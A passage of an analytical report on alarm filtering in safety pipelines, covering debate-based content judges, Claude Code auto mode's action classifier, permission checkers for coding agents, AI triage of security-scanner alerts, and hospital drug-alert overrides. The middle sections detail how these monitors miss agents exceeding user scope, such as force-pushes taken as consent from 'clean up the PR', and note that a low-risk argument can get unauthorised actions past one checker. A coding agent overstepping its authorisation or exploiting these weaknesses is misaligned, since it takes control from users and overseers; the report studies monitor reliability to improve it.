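The clearest success for a defence role comes from a system that uses it only in training. *ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent, a Chinese internet company, adapts its advert screening to new rules. When the rules change, old labels become unreliable. For example, an advert that once passed review may now break a rule against exploiting parents' anxiety about school admissions.

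To correct the labels, the screening model argues that an old advert breaks the new rules, a strong second model defends the advert, and an umpire that can look up the rules decides. The defender might argue that a promise to teach six years of mathematics in 15 days is only a figure of speech. The umpire's decisions then guide the training of the screening model, which judges live adverts without a debate.

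When Ji and colleagues left the defender out of training, the finished model's precision fell from 79.5% to 68.4% and its catch rate from 83.6% to 81.2%. For every 100 adverts that broke a new rule, the model trained with a defender caught about 84 and raised 22 false alarms, while the model trained without one caught about 81 and raised 38. Another training run might reverse the small difference in catch rates, but the defender reduced false alarms without an obvious increase in misses.

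Using a defence role in training is also less risky than using one in live review. If the umpire wrongly accepts an excuse during training, it mislabels one example, which the others may outweigh. The same mistake in live review lets a harmful advert through. But if the umpire repeatedly accepts the same bad excuse during training, the screening model would learn to accept it too.

Tencent also tried the full system on a small part of its live traffic. The rate at which violations got through, measured by experts who rechecked the adverts, fell from 1.42% to 0.92%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 0.35% to 0.32%. This is good evidence for the new training process as a whole, but it does not show how much the defender contributed, because the comparison was with Tencent's existing system.

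### Debates tested only as a whole

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) adds a defence role to a judge that decides whether a chatbot's response is harmful. The system retrieves the passages of a written policy most relevant to the response. An attacker then argues that the response breaks the policy or could lead to real harm. A defender argues that it complies, that an exemption such as research applies, or that the harm would be hard to carry out.

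The judge scores the response from 1 to 3 for how badly it breaks the rules and from 1 to 3 for its practical danger, then adds the scores. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe. This limits how much the defender can achieve with a single argument. If the response scores 3 for breaking the rules, convincing the judge that the harm is impractical can only lower the total to 4, which is borderline. A pipeline could send such a response to a person.

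Suleymanov and colleagues tested CourtGuard on responses to nine kinds of attack, which three people had labelled by hand.

| Judge | Rounds of debate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard with GPT-OSS-20B | 1 | 95.7% | 10.9% |
| CourtGuard with GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 95.7% | 11.5% |
| CourtGuard with Llama-3-70B | 1 | 82.6% | 6.3% |
| CourtGuard with Llama-3-70B | 2 | 87.8% | 5.7% |
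| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | none | 90.1% | 6.9% |

The second round improved Llama's results on both measures but made no difference to GPT-OSS's. The last row shows a specialised OpenAI model that reads a policy and judges alone. It caught fewer harmful responses than CourtGuard with GPT-OSS but also raised fewer false alarms. Their discrimination was similar, with a *d*′ of 2.77 for the specialised model and 2.95 for CourtGuard. So a judge that hears a defender can still catch nearly all harmful responses.

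Suleymanov and colleagues varied the policy texts and the number of rounds but never removed only the defender, so it is unknown whether the defender contributed anything. The policies appear to have helped more. On a benchmark called JailJudge, GPT-OSS was right 81.7% of the time without policy retrieval, 84.0% with two rounds of debate and one policy, and 88.7% with a second policy added. With Llama, the figures were 83.3%, 82.3% and 87.0%, so debate with one policy did not improve accuracy.

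*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* has the same limitation.

 

In that 2025 paper, a judge's agreement with a benchmark's labels rose from 0.57 without debate to 0.73 after three rounds, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the gain came in the first round, and fourth and fifth rounds did not help. The comparison removes the whole debate, so any of its participants could be responsible for the gain.

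A debate can also reduce misses. In *MABPD* (2026), several AI agents look for bias and then debate their findings. Removing the debate lowered the catch rate from 85.2% to 65.6%, while precision stayed above 93%. The effect of a debate on the threshold therefore depends on who takes part and what their instructions are.

Removing a role that favours alarms may be simpler than adding one that opposes them. In *DiscernBench* (2026), teams of AI specialists decide whether a case needs escalation. When the "oversight specialist" was removed, unnecessary escalations fell from 41.9% to 22.7% for teams using Phi-4 and from 23.7% to 20.8% for teams using Gemini 2.5 Pro, while overall scores stayed fairly stable. A designer whose pipeline raises too many false alarms could try this before adding a defender.

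### Saving long debates for hard cases

*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents ARCADE, a court-style system for judging whether posts that combine text and images are hateful. Such posts are hard to judge because a harmless caption and a harmless picture can be hateful together, while a slur can be harmless if the post condemns it. ARCADE's prosecutor starts by presuming that a post is hateful, and its defender presumes that it isn't.

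The prosecutor first scans each post for obvious hate. If it finds some, it makes one accusation, the defender replies once, and the judge decides. If it finds none, it looks for hidden meanings. Posts with signs of hidden meanings get a debate of up to three rounds, and the rest are cleared without a debate. Of 1,172 test posts, 748 got the single exchange, 250 got the longer debate, and 174 were cleared without a debate, all of which were harmless.

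With this sorting, the judge classified 79.95% of posts correctly. When every post got the long debate, accuracy fell to 74.47%, still above the 70.61% the model achieved alone. Sun, Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to over-interpreting posts whose meaning was already plain. On an older collection of hateful memes, sorting made a difference of only about one percentage point, which could be chance.

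ARCADE helped most with harmless posts that contain something hateful. GPT-4o's accuracy on these rose from 39% to 77% with ARCADE. But its catch rate for hateful posts fell from 94% to 86%, and the published figures imply that its *d*′ rose only from about 1.97 to 2.10. The catch rate fell for six of the nine models tested and rose for the other three, including GPT-5, whose rate rose from 68% to 86%. As with CourtGuard, no test removed only the defender.

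The quality of the judge mattered more than the quality of the advocates. Accuracy was 70.3% when a weak model judged and a strong one argued both sides, and 73.8% when the roles were reversed. A company that can afford only one strong model should therefore probably use it as the judge.

Selective effort can also help without a defence role. In *MV-Debate* (Lu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), four AI agents examined posts from different viewpoints while another pointed out errors in their reasoning. The system kept revised answers only if they raised the judge's scores by a set amount. This cut unnecessary rounds of criticism by more than 60%, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

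Deciding which cases need debate adds a risk to a safety pipeline, because this sorting step can release harmful cases before they are debated. ARCADE's prosecutor released no hateful posts at this step, but it was looking for hate and had instructions to presume guilt. A sorting step with instructions to save time might release some.

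## Measurements of AI filters that remove alarms

Unlike a defence role, a filter has no judge reviewing its decisions, so the important measures are the shares of false alarms and real alarms it dismisses. Anthropic has published enough about Claude Code's auto mode to calculate both.

### Auto mode's two checks

Most of Claude Code's actions never reach the classifier. Fixed rules let it read files and edit those inside the user's project. Shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do more damage go to the classifier's quick check. The slower check then reconsiders any action the quick check flags. Both read the same material, but the quick check answers yes or no without reasoning.

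Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, on 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

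The slower check dismissed about 95% of the false alarms. It also dismissed about 11% of the real alarms about overeager actions, which lowered the catch rate from 93.4% to 83%, and about 4% of the real alarms about data leaks.

This filter does much better than a higher threshold would. If Anthropic had raised the quick check's threshold until it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, that check would have caught about 59% of the overeager actions, compared with 83% for the two checks together. The filter raised *d*′ from about 2.9 to 3.6 on overeager actions and from about 3.5 to 4.2 on data leaks. It also raised the overall threshold, with *k* going from about −0.1 to 0.8 on the overeager set, so misses increased even though discrimination improved.

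The figures for overeager actions are rough. A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions is about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Even at 30%, the two checks would catch 70% of these actions, more than the estimated 59% for a higher threshold, but that estimate depends on the same 52 actions. The dangerous and harmless actions also came from separate collections, so *d*′ might differ for actions from one group of users. Anthropic found the 52 actions in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier might miss more often.

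The improvement is surprising because Noumi and colleagues warned against using two prompts to the same model. Both of auto mode's checks ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with prompts that differed only in the final instruction, and the slower check had no new evidence. It presumably did better because it could reason before answering.

Anthropic uses the quick check to reduce cost, since most actions pass it and need no reasoning. If the slower check read every action, it would miss no more than 17% of the overeager ones, because removing the quick check could only let it see more of the dangerous actions.

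### Whether the extra misses are worth it

Fewer false alarms can improve safety by keeping users from switching auto mode off. They can't improve it by making a human reviewer more attentive, because auto mode blocks actions automatically. Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A session of harmless actions would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions on average at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and after about 5,000 at 0.4%.

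Users who find this too disruptive can turn off all permission checks, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start that way. Suppose everyone would keep auto mode on if it included the slower check, but some users would turn off all checks if it didn't. The slower check would then prevent more overeager actions than it lets through if those users account for more than about 11% of such actions. The published error rates don't measure how many users would turn off all checks.

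Anthropic says that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run with no checks, but arguably a step back for people who approve every action carefully. Its later study of 1,053 testers suggests that careful approval is uncommon.

### Weak evidence of consent

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from the weakness described earlier, in which the classifier detects a danger but wrongly treats something the user said as permission for it. For example, it accepted a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of one similar action as general permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to prevent these mistakes, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

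Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the transcript before the classifier reads it, so that the agent's justifications can't lead to a bad decision. For example, an agent may write that a command is safe because "the user implicitly approved it earlier", or that it created the files it is about to delete. Anthropic also removes the agent's tool outputs, because a web page or file could contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions.

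Anthropic also tested the classifier on overeager actions with other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made it perform worse. Showing it only the actions gave the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. So a filter can't simply ignore the user's words, even though they can lead it to dismiss alarms wrongly as well as rightly.

Without tool outputs, however, the classifier can't determine whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up that ID or made it up, or whose job it is. Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts that do not come from the agent's account, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It made most of these changes after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the system with synthetic examples. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen,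 the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

### When nobody has stated the limits

Vague requests make it much harder to tell whether a user has authorised an action. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that had a clear purpose but did not specify exactly what it could change. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the authorised scope, partly because agents often edited project files instead of running commands, and auto mode's classifier does not check those edits. Even among the actions it checked, the classifier blocked only 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, which is no better than guessing.

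These rates do not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the requests were deliberately ambiguous. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same requests to find out what information was missing. It recorded 143 out-of-scope actions by Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Of these, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs, such as a rule that the agent could delete only the user's own files.

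Yang, Zhou and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits and had the products' checkers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell in all three products, which changing the threshold could not have achieved. Stronger models were much less useful than the added sentence. Without that sentence, a stronger model missed 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, while the usual model missed 77. But the added sentences came from the test's answer key, so they were more complete than anything a typical user would write.

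Tool outputs helped checkers once the limits were clear. In a common test procedure with nine models, checkers that knew the limits missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations when they could not see tool outputs, and 4% when they could. A command to cancel a job may contain only its number, so the checkers needed the outputs to see whose job it was. Knowing that a job belonged to someone else helped only if the checker also knew that the user was limited to their own jobs.

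Another reason Codex's checker gave for letting actions through was their limited risk. The checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. After Yang, Zhou and colleagues added the limits, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. In 15 of the 16 approvals, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. A true statement about low risk could therefore be enough for a dismissal role to get an unauthorised action past this checker, without a false excuse.

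### Dismissing real software flaws

Security scanners allow larger tests of AI filters because researchers can plant flaws in programs and know which alarms are real. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) used AI agents to filter alarms from four scanners on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which contain a planted flaw. Before filtering, at least one scanner raised an alarm on 98.3% of the programs without a planted flaw. The best filter, the agent software SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, reduced this to 6.3%.

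Xiong and Zhang then gave the same filter the programs with real flaws. It dismissed 314 of the 1,411 it finished reviewing, or 22%. It still distinguished flawed programs from sound ones better than CodeQL, the most accurate scanner, with a *d*′ of about 2.3 compared with 1.4. But its performance varied greatly between kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (running an attacker's code in a user's browser) | 0.4% |
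| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Insecure cookies | 50.0% |
| Mixing trusted and untrusted data | 77.1% |
| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing (outdated ways of scrambling data) | 84.5% |

The last four kinds make up about 27% of the real flaws but 92% of the wrongful dismissals. For injection flaws, the agent could trace an attacker's input through the program to see whether it reached a dangerous command. Judging the other kinds often requires knowing which algorithms are too weak or how the system is set up. The agent may have dismissed these alarms as only advice about good practice, or assumed protections that did not exist. False alarms about weak cryptography were also among the hardest to remove, so the agent was poor at telling real cryptography flaws from false alarms.

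The concentration fits the miss hypothesis. "This is outdated, but nobody could exploit it" is a plausible innocent explanation, and it is often true.

A filter's results also depend on its underlying model. Xiong and Zhang tested 50 alarms from real Java projects, of which 31 were false. With the agent software OpenHands, GPT-5 dismissed 93% of the false alarms but also two thirds of the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4 dismissed 68% of the false alarms and 11% of the real ones, and DeepSeek Chat dismissed 39% of the false alarms and none of the real ones. The samples were small, with no more than 19 real alarms for each model, but the differences suggest that a company could greatly change its filter's threshold by accident when it replaces the model.

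### What a filter gains by checking

In another test, Xiong and Zhang compared ways of using Claude Sonnet 4 on 50 alarms from recent C and C++ projects. They chose code newer than the model's training data, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

| Version of the filter | False alarms dismissed | Real alarms dismissed | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that explores the code | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 | 3.5 |
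| Model given the same files, without exploring | 8 of 22 | 1 of 28 | 1.5 |
| Model with instructions from an earlier filter | 17 of 22 | 9 of 28 | 1.2 |

The earlier filter's instructions made the model dismiss more real alarms as well as more false ones, so they mostly changed its threshold for dismissing an alarm. The agent dismissed even more false alarms and only one real one. It could, for example, search for later uses of a variable that a scanner had reported as unused. The model did much worse than the agent even when it received every file the agent had opened, so the agent's advantage came from deciding what to check next.

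EVIDENT, a filter that combines a language model with a program-analysis tool, lost similarly few real alarms. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), the version using GPT-5.5 dismissed 102 of 160 false alarms and kept all 40 real ones. With only 40 real alarms in the test, EVIDENT could still have a true loss rate of up to about 7%. With weaker models it removed fewer false alarms, largely because it left up to 47 alarms unresolved, which is safer than dismissing alarms it can't judge.

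Checking helps less when the check can't tell real alarms from false ones. The website filter by Sun and colleagues removed 16 of 70 real alarms, or 1.6 for every false alarm it removed. A simpler filter that looked for fixed patterns in the responses labeled all 52 of the alarms it covered as false.

Sun and colleagues improved the filter's instructions by telling the model where each kind of evidence would appear on the page and warning it about misleading text. These changes kept the filter from removing six real alarms without letting any more false ones through, although a gain that small could be chance. Some of the guidance applied only to one of the two test websites. When they left out the part about that site's unusual error pages, the filter removed none of the site's five false alarms. A filter tuned on one system may therefore be of little use on another.

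### Removing a verifier

Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, measured the effect of a filter by removing it from an AI agent that attacks a web application and reports the flaws it finds. The filter is a second model, the verifier, which reviews each finding before it goes into the report. Moutesidis fixed the method in advance and ran the agent 20 times on a deliberately vulnerable online shop, ten times with the verifier and ten without.

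The system discarded a median of two findings per run with the verifier and none without it. Median precision was 47% with the verifier and 35% without. The agent reported 25% of the flaws on a fixed list with the verifier and 20% without, a difference that could be due to chance. There was no sign that the verifier caused more misses, but ten runs with it and ten without were too few to rule that out.

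A follow-up of 40 runs on two applications examined the verifier's mistakes and separated its effect from that of a set of fixed rules for accepting findings. The rules removed no false findings by themselves, and nearly all the filtering came from the verifier. With both in place, the system kept 76 of 81 real findings and discarded about 14 of 62 false ones. Moutesidis had set a target of keeping at least 90% of real findings, with 95% confidence. The system kept 94% but missed the target because the lower confidence limit was 87.5%. An AI model from the same family as the agent and the verifier labeled the findings as real or false, so it may make the same mistakes they do.

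In one case, the verifier wrongly dismissed a finding that the agent had taken over another user's account. The verifier required an exact quotation as proof, but a privacy rule had hidden the part of the record that identified the user, so there was nothing to quote. Strict evidence requirements can make a verifier miss real incidents when records are incomplete.

Unlike a pure filter, the verifier could also restore findings. Across the follow-up, simple rules that ran earlier had wrongly marked five real findings as false, and the verifier restored three of them. In runs without a verifier, nothing corrected such mistakes.

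The next table compares the filters that have figures for both kinds of alarm.

| Filter | False alarms dismissed | Real alarms dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, overeager actions | 95% | 11% |
| Auto mode, data leaks | 95% | 4% |
| Xiong and Zhang, planted Java flaws | 94% | 22% |
| Xiong and Zhang, recent C and C++ code | 95% | 4% |
| EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 | 64% | 0% |
| Sun and colleagues, websites | 48% | 23% |
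| Moutesidis, verifier and rules | 23% | 6% |

Auto mode removed twice as large a share of false alarms as the website filter and lost a smaller share of real ones. The tasks are too different to rank the filters, but removing more false alarms does not require losing more real ones.

### Reviewers told to reject

None of these filters was instructed to argue for dismissal regardless of the evidence. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) comes closer. Over 31 days, Agarwal used AI agents to look for flaws in widely used software. Some agents were assigned to disprove each candidate flaw, while others argued that it was real. Candidates that survived had to pass a practical test where possible.

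The process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates and left about 36. Outside experts confirmed some of the results. Four of the flaws received a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. But in two cases, the reviewers all agreed and were badly wrong.

The mistaken endorsement came from an early search of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. More than 80 agents took part, and all ten assigned to review one supposed flaw confirmed it. The flaw would have let an attacker decrypt messages by sending altered copies and watching how the software responded. A fresh agent then compiled the software and ran three tests. The two responses that should have differed were identical, so the flaw did not exist. All the reviewers had made the same wrong assumption about what happens to an altered message. Agarwal then made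 practical tests a required step.

The mistaken rejection concerned lcms2, a library that manages colour in images. Reviewers unanimously rejected a real flaw because triggering it seemed to require a file of at least 174 megabytes, which an attacker would have trouble delivering. An agent assigned to search for other ways to trigger the flaw found one that needed only 4.8 kilobytes. A person overruled the rejection, and the flaw became CVE-2026-41254. The reviewers' objection was reasonable given what they knew, but none of them had looked hard enough for a counterexample.

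Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that a dismissal is right, especially if they share a model and its assumptions. A reviewer from a different model family caught about five false candidates that had passed the earlier reviews, but Agarwal did not test each part of the process separately, so how much each part contributed is unclear.

Agarwal also did not measure how many real flaws the process rejected. One of the roughly 135 rejected candidates is known to have been a real flaw. If one rejection in 20 was wrong, the process discarded about seven real flaws, compared with the roughly 36 candidates it kept.

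### Why wrongful dismissals rarely come to light

Companies that use filters can easily count the alarms that remain, but they usually discover a wrongly dismissed alarm only if the danger later causes harm and someone traces the harm to the filter.

OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false-positive rates in the company's tool for finding software flaws fell by more than 50%. This could be because the tool got better at telling real flaws from false alarms or because it used a higher threshold for reporting flaws, and the figure doesn't show which.

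The same difficulty arises in real traffic with Codex's permission checker, which reviews actions that would leave the agent's sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The edge of the sandbox acts as a very sensitive monitor. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 reached the checker, and it let 713 of them run. Most of those were probably harmless, but the approvals alone don't show how many were not.

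Trębacz and colleagues checked the approval rate against actions that users had approved, which is a weak standard if users approve nearly everything. To estimate misses, they had to use synthetic dangerous actions. The checker missed 9.7% of the overeager actions in that test. On the ambiguous requests that Yang, Zhou and colleagues used, a later version missed more than 90%. A miss rate measured on artificial cases can therefore differ greatly from the rate on the cases that matter.

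Reading a small sample of dismissed alarms would also probably miss the real ones. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous and that auto mode's error rates on ordinary and overeager actions apply. The slower check would then dismiss about 810 alarms, of which about one would be real. Someone who read 100 of them at random would have about a 12% chance of finding it, assuming they recognised it.

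## Hospital records: overridden alerts and dismissed screening recalls

Hospitals are better placed than AI companies to find out which alarms were wrongly dismissed, because hospitals record both the alarm and what later happened to the patient.

Much of the evidence concerns prescribing alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of rules. It may warn that the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug or already takes it, that it interacts with another drug, or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. Some alerts interrupt the order until the doctor responds, while others appear beside it. Alerts called hard stops block the order altogether. The doctor can override any other alert, which means going ahead with the order anyway.

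A doctor who overrides an alert acts as a filter, since nobody else has to agree. But the alert is about the doctor's own decision, so the doctor is more like a user approving a command from their own agent than like auto mode's slower check. The doctor may have information about the patient that the software lacks, but has already concluded that the drug is a good idea.

### How often doctors override alerts

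*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and researchers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Both rates varied with the subject of the alert. The table gives the lowest and highest results from individual studies.

| Subject of the alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
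|---|---|---|
| Allergies | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drugs | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug interactions | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Risks to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Doctors in these studies were usually right to override allergy alerts, partly because the alerts are too broad. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) explains that the software often warns about whole classes of related drugs, and that people sometimes record ordinary side effects as allergies.

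The share of interaction alert overrides judged appropriate varies too widely for differences between doctors to easily explain. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged 68% of overrides appropriate, in a sample from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Another study in the review, by some of the same researchers and covering the same three years, judged only 12% appropriate. The choice of cases and the standard for judging them probably account for much of the gap.

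Newer studies report override rates at least as high. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) found that doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts over two and a half years. Four in five alerts were for duplicate drugs, and a doctor could set off several by combining tablets of different strengths for a single dose of warfarin, a blood thinner.

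Alsaidan and colleagues judged 79% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate. Overrides of allergy alerts were least often appropriate, at 62% for one kind and 43% for another, both lower than in any study in the earlier review. The sample gave rare kinds of alert nearly as much weight as common ones. If each kind were weighted by how often it occurred, about 87% of overrides would have been appropriate, but more than half a million would still have been inappropriate.

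### Why a 90% override rate is not a 90% error rate

Overriding an alert is a mistake only if the doctor should have acted on it. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed the records behind 382 alerts in a Korean emergency department and found that only 28 were relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 355 of the alerts (93%), and 340 of those overrides were justified.

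The other 15 overrides were mistakes. They make up only 4% of all the alerts, so Park and colleagues could judge 92% of the doctors' responses appropriate even though the doctors overrode more than half of the 28 relevant alerts. The doctors were still more likely to override irrelevant alerts (96%) than relevant ones (54%).

These figures are rough because there were few relevant alerts, the reviewers often disagreed about whether a response was appropriate, and Park and colleagues deliberately chose kinds of alert that doctors often overrode.

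A lower override rate can come with far more inappropriate overrides. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 78% of alerts about drugs that can be risky for patients with weak kidneys, but only 29% of the overrides sampled were appropriate. If that sample was typical, more than half of all the kidney alerts were inappropriately overridden, compared with 4% of the alerts in the Korean study.

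The trade news site EHRIntelligence describes a study in which clinicians overrode every one of about 42,000 alerts. Reviewers still judged 90.5% of the overrides appropriate for "dose change" alerts and 76.5% for "avoid medication" alerts.

Some overridden alerts are correct but come too late to be useful. According to *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one interaction alert in eleven justified a change before the patient's next regular visit. In the rest, the doctor was already dealing with the interaction or it didn't matter for that patient. A monitor that can't see that a user has already taken precautions would raise similar alarms.

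### How reviewers judge an override

In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists, doctors or nurses wrote criteria for each kind of alert, based on guidelines and published research. They then compared the doctor's reason for the override with the patient's chart. In the studies that reported agreement between reviewers, kappa was high, at 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the Korean study, kappa was only 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor had responded well. High agreement shows that reviewers applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be too lenient or too strict.

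The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts are weak evidence by themselves. Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and that they would adjust the dose (27%). Both are promises of later action, and Poly and colleagues note that the studies did not confirm that doctors had understood the danger and monitored the patient before they overrode the alert.

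In the records that Alsaidan and colleagues studied, doctors gave no reason for 38% of alert overrides. When they typed their own reasons, about two thirds of the entries were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh". A company that required people to justify each dismissed alarm might collect similar entries, whereas an AI reviewer would be more likely to write something plausible every time.

Some hospitals have a second person review overridden alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions, the software's most serious category. Pharmacists made recommendations for only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted about four in five of those recommendations.

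### Harm after inappropriate overrides

Five of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review compared harm after appropriate and inappropriate overrides, and all five found more harm after inappropriate ones. For dose alerts, one study counted 5.0 harmful drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones.

An intensive care study that also counted potential harm found a larger difference, with 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The gap was widest for kidney alerts, with 30.8 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and none for appropriate ones. After statistical adjustment, the odds of harm were about six times as high after an inappropriate override, and patients stayed in intensive care about two days longer.

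These comparisons suggest that the reviewers identified real risks, but don't measure how much harm the overrides caused. That would require comparing patients whose doctors overrode an alert with similar patients whose doctors followed it. Sicker patients may also have needed riskier drugs.

A reviewer can reasonably dismiss an alarm and still be wrong about the case. If 80% of the overrides in the intensive care study were appropriate, about 40% of the harmful events would have followed a decision that reviewers endorsed.

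Légat and colleagues found only one study of outcomes after overridden allergy alerts, in which harm was infrequent. This is consistent with how often the alerts concern a drug that is only related to one on the patient's allergy list. But a severe allergic reaction can kill, so a low rate of harm per override doesn't show whether dropping the alerts is safe.

### What happened when hospitals removed alerts

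If false alarms make doctors overlook real ones, removing low-value alerts should lead doctors to accept more of the remaining ones. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore tried this in January 2014 by turning off warnings about drug interactions of intermediate severity and keeping those about severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before with the five months after. The researchers looked separately at orders that had set off only one alert, so they could tell which warning a doctor was responding to.

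| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% of 19,217 | 3.9% of 4,461 |
| Allergy | 21.4% of 2,274 | 17.9% of 2,199 |
| Duplicate drug | 7.7% of 18,544 | 7.7% of 23,290 |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but this may be unrelated to alert fatigue. The earlier figure covers both intermediate and severe warnings, while the later one covers only severe ones. If doctors had accepted 3.9% of severe warnings and about 1.5% of intermediate ones all along, the table would show the same rates. The researchers acknowledge that they might have found no change if they had been able to compare only severe warnings.

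The other two rows don't have this problem, because the hospital did not change those alerts. Neither shows any benefit, since doctors accepted the same share of duplicate warnings as before and a smaller share of allergy warnings.

The total number of accepted alerts also fell. Among orders with a single alert, doctors cancelled 398 because of an interaction warning before the change and 175 after it. Across all orders with alerts, they cancelled roughly 3,300 before and 2,900 after. Nobody measured whether the lost cancellations would have protected patients. Some may not have been real cancellations, because the hospital couldn't tell whether a doctor had later ordered the same drug again. Park and colleagues found that doctors in the Korean department often reordered the drug.

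In 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced software it had tailored over two decades with a barely adapted commercial system. Drug interaction alerts that interrupted doctors rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders. Doctors then became less likely to accept warnings about the same pairs of drugs. For citalopram (an antidepressant) with omeprazole (a stomach medicine), acceptance fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

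In March 2016 the hospital turned off the least severe warnings, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance of the most severe warnings rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and of the medium ones from 6.9% to 9.2%. Unlike the earlier figures, these compare warnings of the same severity before and after the change, so they are better evidence that fewer alerts made doctors more responsive. By the earlier break-even condition, the 40% relative rise for the most severe warnings would outweigh losing up to about 28% of the real alarms, if the extra acceptances were the right ones.

 

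Doctors still overrode 87% of the most severe warnings, and how the alerts were presented seems to have mattered more than their number. The old software had blocked the most dangerous combinations outright and prompted the doctor about each of the others as soon as the doctor chose the drug. The new system showed all the warnings together when the doctor signed the orders, and let the doctor override them all with one click.

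### A randomised trial in intensive care

The best evidence comes from a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues set out the plan for it in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*. Between 46% and 90% of intensive care patients face a possible drug interaction, about twice the rate on general wards. But doctors in intensive care watch patients so closely that some of the usual warnings are of little use there. The trial's software warned only about combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. All nine units eventually received the new alerts, in random order.

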